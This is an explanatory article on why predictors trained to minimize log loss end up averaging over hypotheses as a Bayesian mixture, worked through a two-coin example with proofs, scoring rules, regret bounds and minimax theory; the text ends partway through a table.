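# Why predictors trained on log loss average over hypotheses, and what happens to the disagreement among them

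## What are log loss, a Bayesian mixture and a posterior predictive distribution?

A probabilistic predictor takes the observations so far and returns a probability for each possible next observation. Weather services and file compressors use such predictors, and the large language models behind today's chatbots start out as predictors of text. Engineers usually train these models to minimize log loss, a penalty that grows as the probability given to the actual outcome shrinks. In the standard setting, the predictor with the lowest expected log loss averages the forecasts of all the candidate explanations of the data, giving more weight to explanations that have fitted the data better.

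The average is a single set of probabilities, and different combinations of explanations can produce it. A 68 percent chance of heads might come from one explanation that puts the chance at 68 percent, or from two explanations, at 80 and 20 percent, with unequal weights. Understanding the rest of the subject requires a few definitions from statistics and information theory, and a rough picture of how a language model computes its forecast.

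### Log loss

If a forecaster gives probability $q$ to the outcome that happens, the log loss is $-\log_2 q$ bits. A forecaster who gives rain a 50 percent chance loses 1 bit whether or not it rains. One who gives it 90 percent loses 0.15 bits if it rains and 3.32 bits if it stays dry. At 99 percent the losses are 0.01 and 6.64 bits, so the extra confidence lowers the loss by about 0.14 bits if it rains and raises it by more than three bits if it stays dry. A forecaster who gives probability zero to an outcome that then happens has an infinite loss.

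The logarithm also makes losses add up over time, because the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the step-by-step forecasts, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. A forecaster's total loss over a month is therefore minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to that month's exact sequence of weather. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, call this total the code length of the data, because an ideal compressor built on those forecasts would need about that many bits to store the record.

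### Two coins

A drawer holds two coins that look alike. One lands heads with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. Someone picks one at random, each with probability 1/2, and tosses it repeatedly. The predictor is given the results of the tosses but not which coin produced them. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) uses this pair of coins as one of the sources for training and testing small networks.

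Each coin is a *hypothesis*, a candidate account of how the data arise, which gives a probability to every sequence of observations. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, use "generator" and "hypothesis" interchangeably because in their set-up one of the hypotheses generated the data. The *prior* is the set of weights on the hypotheses before any data arrive, here 1/2 and 1/2. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the observed data. For three heads and then a tail, the likelihood of the 0.8 coin is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 0.10, and the likelihood of the 0.2 coin is about 0.006.

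Before the first toss the only sensible weights are the prior ones, and the forecast for heads is

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5.$$

Now the coin lands heads. Bayes' rule turns the prior into the *posterior*, the weights on the hypotheses given the data. For a hypothesis $h$ and data $D$,

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(D)}.$$

The numerator is likelihood times prior. The denominator is the total probability of the data, summed over all the hypotheses, and it makes the new weights add up to one. For the 0.8 coin the numerator is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the denominator is 0.5, so its posterior weight is 0.8. The other coin keeps the remaining 0.2. The forecast for the second toss is then

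$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68.$$

In each product, the first number is a posterior weight and the second is a coin's bias. They happen to be equal because the prior was even and there has been one toss.

The forecast of 0.68 is the *posterior predictive*: the hypotheses' forecasts for the next observation, averaged with the posterior weights. In general, for observations $x_1, \dots, x_t$,

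$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = \sum_h P(h \mid x_{1:t})\,P(x_{t+1} \mid h, x_{1:t}).$$

There is another way to get the same number, and it matters for everything that follows. Instead of averaging forecasts for one toss, average the probabilities that the hypotheses give to whole sequences, and use the prior as weights throughout. The result is the *Bayesian mixture*,

$$P(x_{1:n}) = \sum_h P(h)\,P(x_{1:n} \mid h).$$

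For the two coins, a particular sequence with $a$ heads and $b$ tails has mixture probability $\tfrac12(0.8^a\,0.2^b + 0.2^a\,0.8^b)$. Two heads in a row have probability $\tfrac12(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.34$, and one head has probability 0.5. The posterior predictive is the mixture conditioned on the past, so the probability of a second head after the first is $0.34/0.5 = 0.68$, as before.

| Tosses so far | Mixture probability of those tosses | Posterior weight of the 0.8 coin | Next forecast for heads |
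|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| heads | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| heads, heads | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| heads, heads, heads | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| heads, tails | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The mixture adapts to the data even though its prior weights never change, and Ortega and colleagues warn against reading it as a static average. The weights multiply the probabilities of entire sequences, so a hypothesis that has given low probability to the past contributes little to the total and hardly affects the next forecast. For these coins, every head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by four, because 0.8 is four times 0.2, and every tail divides them by four. A head and a tail cancel, which is why the last row of the table is back at 0.5.

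Grünwald and Roos also point out that a mixture of coins is not itself a coin. The mixture gives the first toss a 0.5 chance of heads, as a fair coin would, but it gives two heads a probability of 0.34 rather than 0.25. Tosses of a coin with a known bias are independent, but tosses under the mixture are not, because the first toss carries information about which coin came out of the drawer.

### Entropy and Kullback–Leibler divergence

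Even a forecaster who had been told which coin it was would lose something on each toss. *Entropy* is that unavoidable part, the expected log loss of a forecaster who uses the true probabilities $p$:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x).$$

It is 0.72 bits per toss for either coin in the drawer, and 1 bit for a fair coin. *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is the expected extra loss from forecasting with probabilities $q$ when the true ones are $p$:

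$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Expected log loss is always the sum of the entropy and the divergence. For the 0.8 coin, a forecast of 0.5 has a divergence of 0.28 bits. Adding the entropy of 0.72 bits gives 1 bit, which is the log loss of a 0.5 forecast however the coin lands. The divergence is zero when $q$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise, so no forecast has a lower expected log loss than the true probabilities.

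This extra loss is a form of *regret* when the comparison is with a forecaster who knew the true hypothesis from the start. If the 0.8 coin is tossed and lands heads, the forecast for heads rises to 0.68 and the expected extra loss on the next toss falls from 0.28 bits to 0.05. The same coin lands tails one time in five, and then the forecast for heads drops to 0.32 and the expected extra loss rises to 0.70 bits. The average over both cases is 0.18 bits, so the first toss helps the predictor on average but sometimes leaves it worse off.

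The same split holds for language models. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) proves that a model's expected loss in predicting text equals the entropy of the text plus the divergence from the text's distribution to the model's. Training can reduce only the divergence.

### How a transformer produces a forecast

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Next-token prediction* is the task of assigning a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the tokens so far. The product of the successive next-token probabilities is the probability of the whole text (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). A model that predicts one token at a time therefore defines a distribution over entire sequences, as the mixture of coins does.

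Most current language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. A transformer first replaces each token with a learned list of numbers, a vector called its embedding, and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. For each position, the attention part computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted sum of information from those positions to the vector. The feed-forward part then transforms each position's vector separately.

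Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each adds its output to what is already there. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

The running total $h_\ell$ is the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that connects all the layers but does no processing itself. What one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

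After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final vector into one score per token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of all the results. This gives the forecast, a set of positive numbers that add up to one. If the vocabulary held only "heads" and "tails", a network that had learned the two-coin problem perfectly would output 0.68 for heads and 0.32 for tails after one head.

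Real models are larger than this. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 61 layers, vectors of 7,168 numbers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens of text (DeepSeek, 2026). Unlike the textbook version, it has a residual stream four vectors wide instead of one, and it is also trained to predict more than one token at a time. After this first stage, known as pre-training, DeepSeek trains specialist versions with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed at a task, and then distils them into a single model. Results about log loss apply most directly to pre-training, and extending them to a finished chatbot requires further argument.

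Attention weights resemble posterior probabilities because they are positive, sum to one and multiply the things they average. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) states that this resemblance alone does not make them posterior probabilities, and works out assumptions under which they are. Attention averages over positions in the text, while a Bayesian mixture averages over explanations of the text. A network could match the Bayesian forecast exactly without any of its attention weights being a posterior probability.

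### Weight and disagreement

How much it matters which hypothesis is right depends on more than the weights. With two hypotheses, where $w$ is the weight on the first and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities they give to some outcome, the averaged forecast is

$$w\,p_1 + (1-w)\,p_2 = p_2 + w\,(p_1 - p_2).$$

Shifting weight between the hypotheses changes the forecast only in proportion to the gap $p_1 - p_2$. Chedid works through two cases, both with a weight of 0.95 on one hypothesis. In the first, the hypotheses give a token probabilities of 0.70 and 0.69. The average is 0.6995, so it hardly matters for forecasting that token which hypothesis is true. In the second, the hypothesis with the larger weight gives a token probability zero and the other gives it 0.8. The average is 0.04, all of which comes from the hypothesis with 5 percent of the weight. If that token appeared, a predictor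 that used only the higher-weighted hypothesis would have an infinite loss, while the mixture would have a loss of 4.6 bits.

*Disagreement* here means how much the hypotheses that still carry weight differ in their predictions. In the drawer example, it is large at the start, when the two coins have equal weight and their forecasts for heads are 0.6 apart. After a long run of heads, very little disagreement is left because one coin has almost no weight, even though the coins' own forecasts haven't changed.

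After one head, the hypotheses forecast 0.8 and 0.2, and their posterior weights are also 0.8 and 0.2, so the output is 0.68. A network that produces this number may have computed the two forecasts separately in its residual stream and then averaged them. It may equally have learned a rule that maps the counts of heads and tails directly to the forecast, without representing the two coins separately. Both methods give the same output, so the output alone can't show whether the network still represents the disagreement between the hypotheses.

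## Why does minimizing expected log loss produce an average over hypotheses?

A predictor that does not know which hypothesis generated its data still has to give one forecast. The forecast that minimizes expected log loss is the posterior predictive. The proof takes a few lines of algebra. Ortega and colleagues present it for neural networks trained on many sequences and credit the result to Philip Dawid, to Vladimir Vovk and to work from 1999.

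### The proof

Suppose each sequence arises in two stages. Chance picks a hypothesis $h$ with probability $P(h)$, and that hypothesis then generates a whole sequence $x = x_{1:n}$ with probability $P(x \mid h)$. The predictor sees the observations one at a time and never sees $h$. Write $Q(x)$ for the product of its step-by-step forecasts, so that its total log loss on the sequence is $-\log_2 Q(x)$. Its expected loss averages over both stages, which makes it a double sum:

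$$L(Q) = \sum_h P(h) \sum_x P(x \mid h)\,\big[-\log_2 Q(x)\big].$$

The loss in the brackets depends on the sequence but not on the hypothesis, because the predictor has only the sequence to go on. Exchanging the two sums therefore leaves the hypotheses together in one place:

$$L(Q) = \sum_x \Big[\sum_h P(h)\,P(x \mid h)\Big]\big[-\log_2 Q(x)\big] = -\sum_x P(x) \log_2 Q(x).$$

The inner sum is the Bayesian mixture $P(x)$, and the hypotheses appear nowhere else, so the loss depends on them only through their mixture. A single machine could produce heads with probability 0.5 on the first flip, then with probability 0.68 after a head or 0.32 after a tail, and continue to follow the mixture's forecast at each later flip. It would generate every sequence with the same probability as the drawer with two coins, so every predictor would have the same expected loss on both.

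What remains is the expected log loss of forecasts $Q$ on data from $P$, also called the *cross-entropy*. Like any expected log loss, it is an entropy plus a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$L(Q) = H(P) + D(P \,\|\, Q).$$

No choice of $Q$ changes the entropy, so the best predictor is the one with the smallest divergence. A standard inequality shows that the divergence cannot fall below zero. For any positive number $z$, $\ln z \le z - 1$, with equality only at $z = 1$. Put $z = Q(x)/P(x)$ and sum over the sequences to which $P$ gives positive probability:

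$$-\ln 2 \cdot D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)} \le \sum_x \big(Q(x) - P(x)\big) \le 0.$$

The last step holds because the probabilities $P(x)$ add up to one over these sequences and the $Q(x)$ add up to at most one. The divergence is zero only if $Q(x) = P(x)$ for every such sequence, so the Bayesian mixture is the unique optimum. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) draw the same conclusion from the same inequality in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*.

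That settles the probabilities of whole sequences. A predictor works step by step, though, and the chain rule of probability connects the two. The optimal forecast for the next observation is the ratio of two mixture probabilities:

$$\frac{P(x_{1:t+1})}{P(x_{1:t})} = \sum_h \frac{P(h)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid h)}{P(x_{1:t})}\,P(x_{t+1} \mid h, x_{1:t}).$$

By Bayes' rule, the fraction inside the sum is the posterior weight $P(h \mid x_{1:t})$, so the right-hand side is the posterior predictive. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves this equivalence for any countable set of hypotheses. If the hypotheses form a continuous range, such as the possible biases of a coin between 0 and 1, an integral replaces the sum.

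The total excess loss is also the sum, over steps, of the expected divergence between the posterior predictive and the predictor's forecast. Every term is zero or positive, so a predictor cannot make up for a bad forecast at one step with its forecasts at other steps.

### One toss of the two coins

The simplest case is the first toss of a coin from the drawer. The 0.8 coin and the 0.2 coin are equally likely, so by the proof, the best forecast is 0.5. The table gives the expected loss in bits for that forecast and three others.

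| Forecast for heads | If it is the 0.8 coin | If it is the 0.2 coin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.65 | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.07 |
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 1.92 | 1.32 |
| 0.20 | 1.92 | 0.72 | 1.32 |

Compared with forecasting 0.5, committing to the 0.8 coin lowers the loss by 0.28 bits if the guess is right and raises it by 0.92 bits if it is wrong. Its average loss is 1.32 bits, and the excess of 0.32 bits over the 0.5 forecast equals the divergence from 0.5 to 0.8. Leaning partly towards one coin, as in the second row, also raises the average loss.

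The proof shows only that the mixture, which forecasts 0.5, is optimal for a predictor that faces both coins equally often and cannot tell them apart. For either coin alone, a different forecast would be better.

### Why training needs no explicit Bayes' rule

The proof used Bayes' rule only at the end, to rewrite a ratio of probabilities. A network can learn that ratio without applying Bayes' rule, and we can see how by counting sequences.

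If 1,000 training sequences, 500 from each coin, match the expected counts exactly, then 400 sequences from the 0.8 coin and 100 from the 0.2 coin start with heads. Among these 500, the second toss is also heads in 320 of the sequences from the 0.8 coin and 20 of those from the 0.2 coin. That makes 340 out of 500, or 68 percent, which is the posterior predictive probability of heads.

The counts also give the posterior weights. Of the 500 sequences that start with heads, 400 come from the 0.8 coin, so its posterior weight is 0.8. Selecting the sequences that share a given past performs the Bayesian update without anyone calculating the weights, and the network only has to match how often each outcome follows that past. Ortega and colleagues call such data *Bayes-filtered* because, given the past, the next observation follows the posterior predictive distribution.

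To train the network, a program picks a hypothesis at random, generates a sequence from it, adds up the network's log loss on that sequence, adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and starts again with a new hypothesis. The loss never uses the label of the hypothesis. Ortega and colleagues call this *meta-learning*, because over many sequences the network learns how to learn from a single one. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts to a new sequence only through its internal activations. Researchers call the same ability *in-context learning* in language models.

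The network need not store posterior weights to do this. If the coin's bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the posterior predictive for heads after $t$ tosses with $n_H$ heads is

$$\frac{n_H + 1}{t + 2}.$$

A predictor can make the Bayes-optimal forecast every time with just two counters and this formula. Feder and Urbanke describe Bayesian prediction in general as two operations, summarizing the past in a way that keeps everything relevant to the forecast and mapping that summary to probabilities. Training can produce both without any step recognizable as Bayes' rule.

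Nobody has to set up the random draws on purpose. Ortega and colleagues also consider a network with finite memory that reads one endless stream from a single deterministic source. Because the memory has finitely many states, at least one must recur infinitely often. If we cut the stream each time that state recurs, the network starts every segment in the same state, but the source may be in a different state each time. The source's state at the cut then plays the role of the hidden hypothesis. The drawback, as they point out, is that nobody controls what the network learns to infer this way.

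### The rival: picking the best-fitting hypothesis

Statisticians knew the value of averaging long before transformers existed. They compared it with the more obvious method of estimating the unknown quantity from the data and then forecasting as if the estimate were true. In *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, Dawid calls this a plug-in forecasting system and compares it with a Bayesian forecasting system, which uses the posterior predictive. "Prequential" is Dawid's term for judging sequential forecasts by how well they predict.

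If a coin drawn from the drawer lands heads on its first toss, the 0.8 coin fits best, so the plug-in method gives heads a probability of 0.8 on the second toss. The expected loss of that forecast is 0.96 bits, compared with 0.90 bits for the Bayesian forecast of 0.68. The plug-in forecast does worse because it treats the coin as certainly the 0.8 coin, when it is only probably that coin.

In 1975, John Aitchison showed that, for a given prior, any plug-in forecast has a larger expected divergence from the truth than the posterior predictive does, as *Asymptotically minimax Bayes predictive densities* (2007) recounts. Like the proof above, this result is an average over the prior. *Bayesian Predictive Density Estimation* (George and Xu, 2010) reports that he also found a stronger result for normal and gamma distributions, where averaging with a flat prior beats plugging in the maximum-likelihood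 estimate whatever the true parameter is.

Suppose we observe one measurement $x$ from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance 1, and want to forecast a second measurement from the same distribution. The plug-in forecast is a normal distribution centred on $x$ with variance 1. The Bayesian forecast has the same centre but variance 2, because it adds the uncertainty about the mean to the scatter of the new measurement. For every value of the mean, the expected extra loss compared with knowing the mean is 0.72 bits for the plug-in forecast and 0.50 bits for the Bayesian forecast.

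George and Xu report, however, that when the unknown mean has three or more dimensions, Bayesian forecasts from certain other priors beat the flat-prior forecast. The case for averaging over hypotheses is thus much stronger than the case for any particular set of weights. Statisticians now treat the basic optimality result as a premise. *An Entropy-Energy Identity for Predictive Kullback-Leibler Regret in Infinitely Divisible Location Models* (2026), for example, states it in one line, then examines which priors give forecasts that no rival can beat everywhere.

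### What is special about log loss

Much of the result also holds for penalties other than log loss. A *scoring rule* is any function that turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. It is *strictly proper* if forecasters minimize their expected penalty only by reporting the probabilities they believe. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, show that every proper score has its own entropy and divergence, and that the expected penalty is always their sum. For log loss, these are Shannon entropy and KL divergence. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and its divergence is $(p - q)^2$.

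An expected penalty is an average over outcomes, weighted by their true probabilities, and so it is linear in those probabilities, a property that *Water from Two Rocks* (2018) notes for proper scores in general. Let $S(p, q)$ be the expected penalty for forecasting $q$ when the truth is $p$, and let $w_h$ be the weight on hypothesis $h$, which forecasts $p_h$. Linearity gives

$$\sum_h w_h\,S(p_h, q) = S\Big(\sum_h w_h\,p_h,\; q\Big).$$

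Because the scoring rule is strictly proper, the right-hand side has its unique minimum at $q = \sum_h w_h\,p_h$, the mean forecast. This holds for any strictly proper scoring rule, not only log loss. Under the Brier score, for example, the mean forecast of 0.5 on the first toss from the drawer has an expected score of 0.25, while a forecast of 0.8 has an expected score of 0.34.

The optimum also extends to many steps under strictly proper scores other than log loss. Dawid and Musio's *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) shows that adding up strictly proper one-step scores gives a strictly proper score for the whole sequence. A network trained to minimize the Brier score at every step would therefore have the same ideal forecasts as one trained on log loss.

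The logarithm also makes the losses additive, so the total is the same however the sequence is divided. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) makes this point for two events, where the log score is the same whether the forecaster predicts one and then the other, or both jointly. Suppose both tosses come up heads. The mixture loses 1 bit on the first toss and 0.56 on the second, for a total of 1.56. It gives two heads a joint probability of 0.34, and $-\log_2 0.34$ is also 1.56. The quadratic score, which adds up the squared gaps between forecast and result for all possible outcomes, lacks this property. It gives the mixture a penalty of 0.70 when applied toss by toss, but 0.60 when applied once to the four possible pairs.

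Because of this additivity, the penalty that training minimizes is also the quantity that sets the weights in the average. A hypothesis's likelihood is 2 raised to the power of minus its total log loss, so

$$P(h \mid x_{1:t}) \propto P(h)\,2^{-\text{loss}_h(x_{1:t})}.$$

After three heads, the 0.8 coin has a total log loss of 0.97 bits and the 0.2 coin has 6.97. This six-bit gap corresponds to odds of $2^6$, or 64 to 1, in favor of the 0.8 coin. Running totals of Brier scores cannot be converted into posterior weights this way.

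Log loss is also *local*, meaning that it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Dawid and Musio say that it is essentially the only proper score with this property.

The best forecast also depends on the direction of the divergence. George and Xu cite Aitchison's 1990 observation that the posterior predictive minimizes the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the forecast but not the symmetrized version, which adds the divergence in the opposite direction. After one head from the drawer, minimizing only the opposite divergence would give a forecast of 0.70 instead of 0.68, and minimizing the symmetrized version would give a forecast between the two. Expected log loss always involves the divergence from truth to forecast, because the outcomes come from the truth.

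### When the result applies to a trained network

The theorem identifies the best possible predictor, but a particular network may not reach it. According to Genewein and colleagues, a network does so only if some setting of its weights produces the optimal forecasts and training converges to that setting.

To match the mixture, the network must be large enough and must also have memory. Genewein and colleagues prove that a predictor whose forecasts do not depend on past observations cannot in general match the mixture, however complicated a function it can compute. In the drawer example, the best such predictor always forecasts 0.5 and loses 1 bit per toss, while the mixture's expected loss falls towards 0.72 bits. The argument extends to predictors that use only a fixed number of past steps, although a longer window should allow a closer approximation. Transformers and recurrent networks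 do have access to the past, but how well they can summarize it with limited memory and a limited number of layers remains an open question.

Data matter because training minimizes the average loss over the sequences seen, which only approximates the expected loss in the proof. The two can differ drastically when there are few sequences and the network is large enough. The proof holds for any distribution over sequences, including one that weights each training sequence equally, and the predictor with the lowest loss on that distribution has memorized the training set. If no two training sequences begin the same way, it predicts the rest of each one with certainty. The theory usually avoids this problem by assuming fresh sequences at every training step.

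Even with plenty of data, training constrains some forecasts much more tightly than others. The excess loss at each step is an average over pasts, so a rare past contributes little. About one sequence in 9,500 from the drawer starts with five heads followed by five tails. The correct forecast at that point is 0.5. A network that forecast 0.8 instead would lose an extra 0.32 bits there, but this would raise its average loss on the eleventh toss by only 0.00003 bits, too little to see on its loss curve. If a past has probability zero in training, the loss does not constrain the forecast at all. Ortega and colleagues make a similar point about sequences longer than any in the training data, where accuracy depends on how the network happens to generalize.

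The test data must also come from the same distribution as the training data, with the same hypotheses in the same proportions. If every test sequence came from the 0.8 coin, a predictor that always said 0.8 would beat the mixture. Feder and Urbanke acknowledge that a network can have a lower loss than the Bayesian reference, without violating any theorem, when they fix some properties of the source in their measurements instead of drawing them from the training prior. They also expect the correspondence between the network and the Bayesian predictor to break down when the training data are not fresh draws from a stable class of sources, because that predictor is then not well defined. Other guarantees for mixtures hold even if the prior is wrong, but they bound the regret rather than establish that the mixture is optimal.

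### Uncertainty about the source and about the network's weights

The average in the theorem is over hypotheses about where the current sequence came from, not over possible settings of the network's weights. The weights are uncertain in a different sense, because another training set or random starting point would have produced a different network.

Suppose a network trains on only 100 sequences from the drawer, and by chance 58 of them come from the 0.8 coin. If it learns those proportions exactly, its forecast for the first toss is 0.548. Two kinds of ignorance affect that number. The first is about which coin is about to be tossed, and the forecast reflects it by lying between 0.2 and 0.8. The second is about the true proportions, which are even, and nothing in the forecast reflects it. More tosses of the same coin reduce the first kind, and more training sequences reduce the second.

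Feder and Urbanke separate the two corresponding kinds of extra loss. The first arises within a sequence because the predictor does not know the source, and even the ideal Bayesian predictor incurs it. The second arises across training sequences because the network has to learn the Bayesian predictor. Feder and Urbanke treat the randomly initialized architecture as a prior over predictors, so the second kind depends on how complex the Bayesian predictor is for that architecture. The gap between a trained network's loss and the ideal Bayesian predictor's loss measures only the second kind.

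A fully Bayesian treatment of the weights would average the forecasts of many networks, each weighted by its probability given the training data. The ordinary practice is to train one network and forecast as if its weights were correct. In Dawid's terms, a well-trained network can be a Bayesian forecaster about the source of its current sequence while being a plug-in forecaster about its own weights.

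This limits what one can learn by training several networks and comparing their outputs, because differences between the outputs reflect uncertainty about the weights. Two perfectly trained networks would both forecast 0.68 after one head, so they would not disagree, even though there would still be a one-in-five chance that the coin was the 0.2 coin.

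## What if no one supplies the weights, or no hypothesis is true?

The derivation in the previous section assumes that a hypothesis is picked at random with known probabilities and that this hypothesis generates the data. When a network is trained, no one has to choose the prior probabilities because, as Genewein and colleagues observe, the frequency of each task in the training data acts as the prior. Someone who finds two odd coins in a drawer has no such frequencies, and may refuse to assign weights to the coins. They may also doubt that either coin produced the tosses they see.

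### The cost of bad weights

Suppose the forecaster averages anyway, with weights that nobody can justify. The mixture probability of a sequence is a sum of non-negative terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them. For a hypothesis $h$ with prior weight $w_h$,

$$P(x_{1:n}) \ge w_h\,P(x_{1:n} \mid h).$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

$$\text{loss}_{\text{mixture}}(x_{1:n}) \le \text{loss}_h(x_{1:n}) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w_h}.$$

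Hutter builds a series of results on this inequality. The inequality holds for every sequence because its derivation requires no assumption about where the sequence came from. With even weights on the two coins in the drawer, the mixture's total loss is never more than 1 bit above that of the better coin, however long the record is. After three heads, for instance, the mixture has lost 1.94 bits and the 0.8 coin has lost 0.97. For a hypothesis with a prior weight of one in a million, the mixture's total loss is at most 20 bits above the hypothesis's own.

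If one of the hypotheses is true, a bounded total also limits how often the forecast can be far off. Hutter shows in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* that the expected total of the mixture's squared errors is at most $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. For the drawer, the expected number of tosses on which the forecast misses the true bias by more than 0.1 is below 35, however long the tossing continues.

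A predictor can also average over an infinite list of hypotheses. Ryabko (2016), in *Things Bayes can't do*, gives the $k$-th hypothesis a weight of $1/(k(k+1))$, and these weights add up to one. The average's total log loss then exceeds that of the thousandth hypothesis by at most 20 bits. This bound is different for each hypothesis, and no single constant covers an infinite list.

Weights can therefore still matter a lot. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2020) gives an example in which the $k$-th hypothesis predicts $k$ zeros and then ones forever, while the actual data are all zeros. Each hypothesis eventually fails, so the mixture depends on the ones further down the list. Over the first hundred zeros, it loses about 7 bits with weights proportional to $1/k^2$ and 99 bits with weights of $2^{-k}$.

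If a coin's bias can be anything between 0 and 1, a smooth prior gives every individual bias zero weight, so the inequality above is useless as it stands. The penalty then grows with the length of the record, but only by about half a bit each time the length doubles. Hutter's intuition is that $n$ tosses determine the bias only to within about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and specifying a number to that accuracy takes about $\tfrac12 \log_2 n$ bits.

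All of these bounds compare the mixture only with the hypotheses on the list. On ten tosses that alternate between heads and tails, each coin in the drawer has a log loss of 13.2 bits, and so does the mixture. The mixture's regret is therefore zero, even though a forecaster who predicted 0.5 every time would have lost only 10 bits.

### The smallest worst-case regret

A forecaster who doesn't want to choose weights can choose the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected regret. Under hypothesis $h$, the expected regret of a forecast $q$ is the divergence $D(p_h \,\|\, q)$. Information theorists call it *redundancy* because it is the expected number of bits that a compressor built on $q$ would waste. The forecaster picks $q$, then an imaginary opponent picks the hypothesis that makes the regret largest, and the problem involves no prior.

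A prior appears in the solution. The *redundancy–capacity theorem* equates the forecaster's best guarantee with a maximum over priors:

$$\min_q \max_h D(p_h \,\|\, q) = \max_w \sum_h w_h\,D(p_h \,\|\, p_w), \qquad p_w = \sum_h w_h\,p_h.$$

The textbook *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) proves it in three steps. First, letting the opponent choose weights $w$ instead of a single hypothesis doesn't change the maximum regret, because an average never exceeds the largest of the numbers being averaged. Second, the average regret is convex in $q$ and linear in $w$, so the minimum over $q$ and the maximum over $w$ can be swapped. Third, the forecaster now chooses $q$ knowing the weights, and the previous section showed that the best choice is then the mixture $p_w$.

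The quantity on the right is the *mutual information* between the hypothesis and the data, the expected number of bits that the data reveal about which hypothesis is true. If we think of the hypothesis as a message and the data as a noisy signal, the maximum is the capacity of the channel, which gives the theorem its name. The weights that achieve this maximum are the *least favourable prior*. *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification* (Feder and Polyanskiy, 2021) traces the theorem to several authors between 1974 and 1980. It credits the earliest of them, Kemperman, with proving that the optimal forecast is unique whenever the worst-case regret is finite.

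The two coins in the drawer are equally biased in opposite directions, so a forecast of 0.5 for one toss minimizes the worst-case expected regret. That regret is 0.278 bits under either coin. The least favourable prior gives the coins equal weight, so a forecaster who has no opinion about them and minimizes worst-case regret makes the same forecast as one who thinks them equally likely.

The equality of the two regrets fits a general pattern. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) shows that a least favourable prior puts all its weight on hypotheses whose regret equals the worst case. The other hypotheses have the same regret or less. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) describes the minimax regret geometrically, as the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the hypotheses. The optimal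 forecast is the centre of that ball, and only the hypotheses on the surface determine the centre's position.

These weights need not match anyone's beliefs. If a coin's bias can be anything from 0 to 1 and it will be tossed only once, the least favourable prior puts half its weight on a coin that always lands heads and half on one that always lands tails. The resulting forecast of 0.5 is reasonable for that toss, but if the coin lands heads, a forecaster who updates this prior will be certain of heads on the next toss. The least favourable prior depends on how many outcomes the forecaster has to predict, and in well-behaved problems it approaches the smooth Jeffreys prior as that number grows, as Grünwald and Dawid recount.

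According to *Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013), Merhav and Feder strengthened the theorem by showing that the minimax forecast is also close to the best available for most of the other hypotheses. The common objection that minimax rules give up too much in ordinary cases to guard against the worst one therefore has less force here.

### Worst-case loss is a different criterion

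A cautious forecaster might care about the loss itself rather than how much it exceeds an informed forecaster's loss. For the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, both criteria lead to a forecast of 0.5, because any other forecast has an expected loss above 1 bit under one of the coins. For a 0.6 coin and a 0.9 coin, the two criteria lead to different forecasts. The table gives expected losses and regrets in bits for one toss.

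| Forecast for heads | Loss, 0.6 coin | Loss, 0.9 coin | Regret, 0.6 coin | Regret, 0.9 coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.971 | 0.795 | 0 | 0.326 |
| 0.75 | 1.049 | 0.574 | 0.078 | 0.105 |
| 0.76 | 1.063 | 0.561 | 0.092 | 0.092 |

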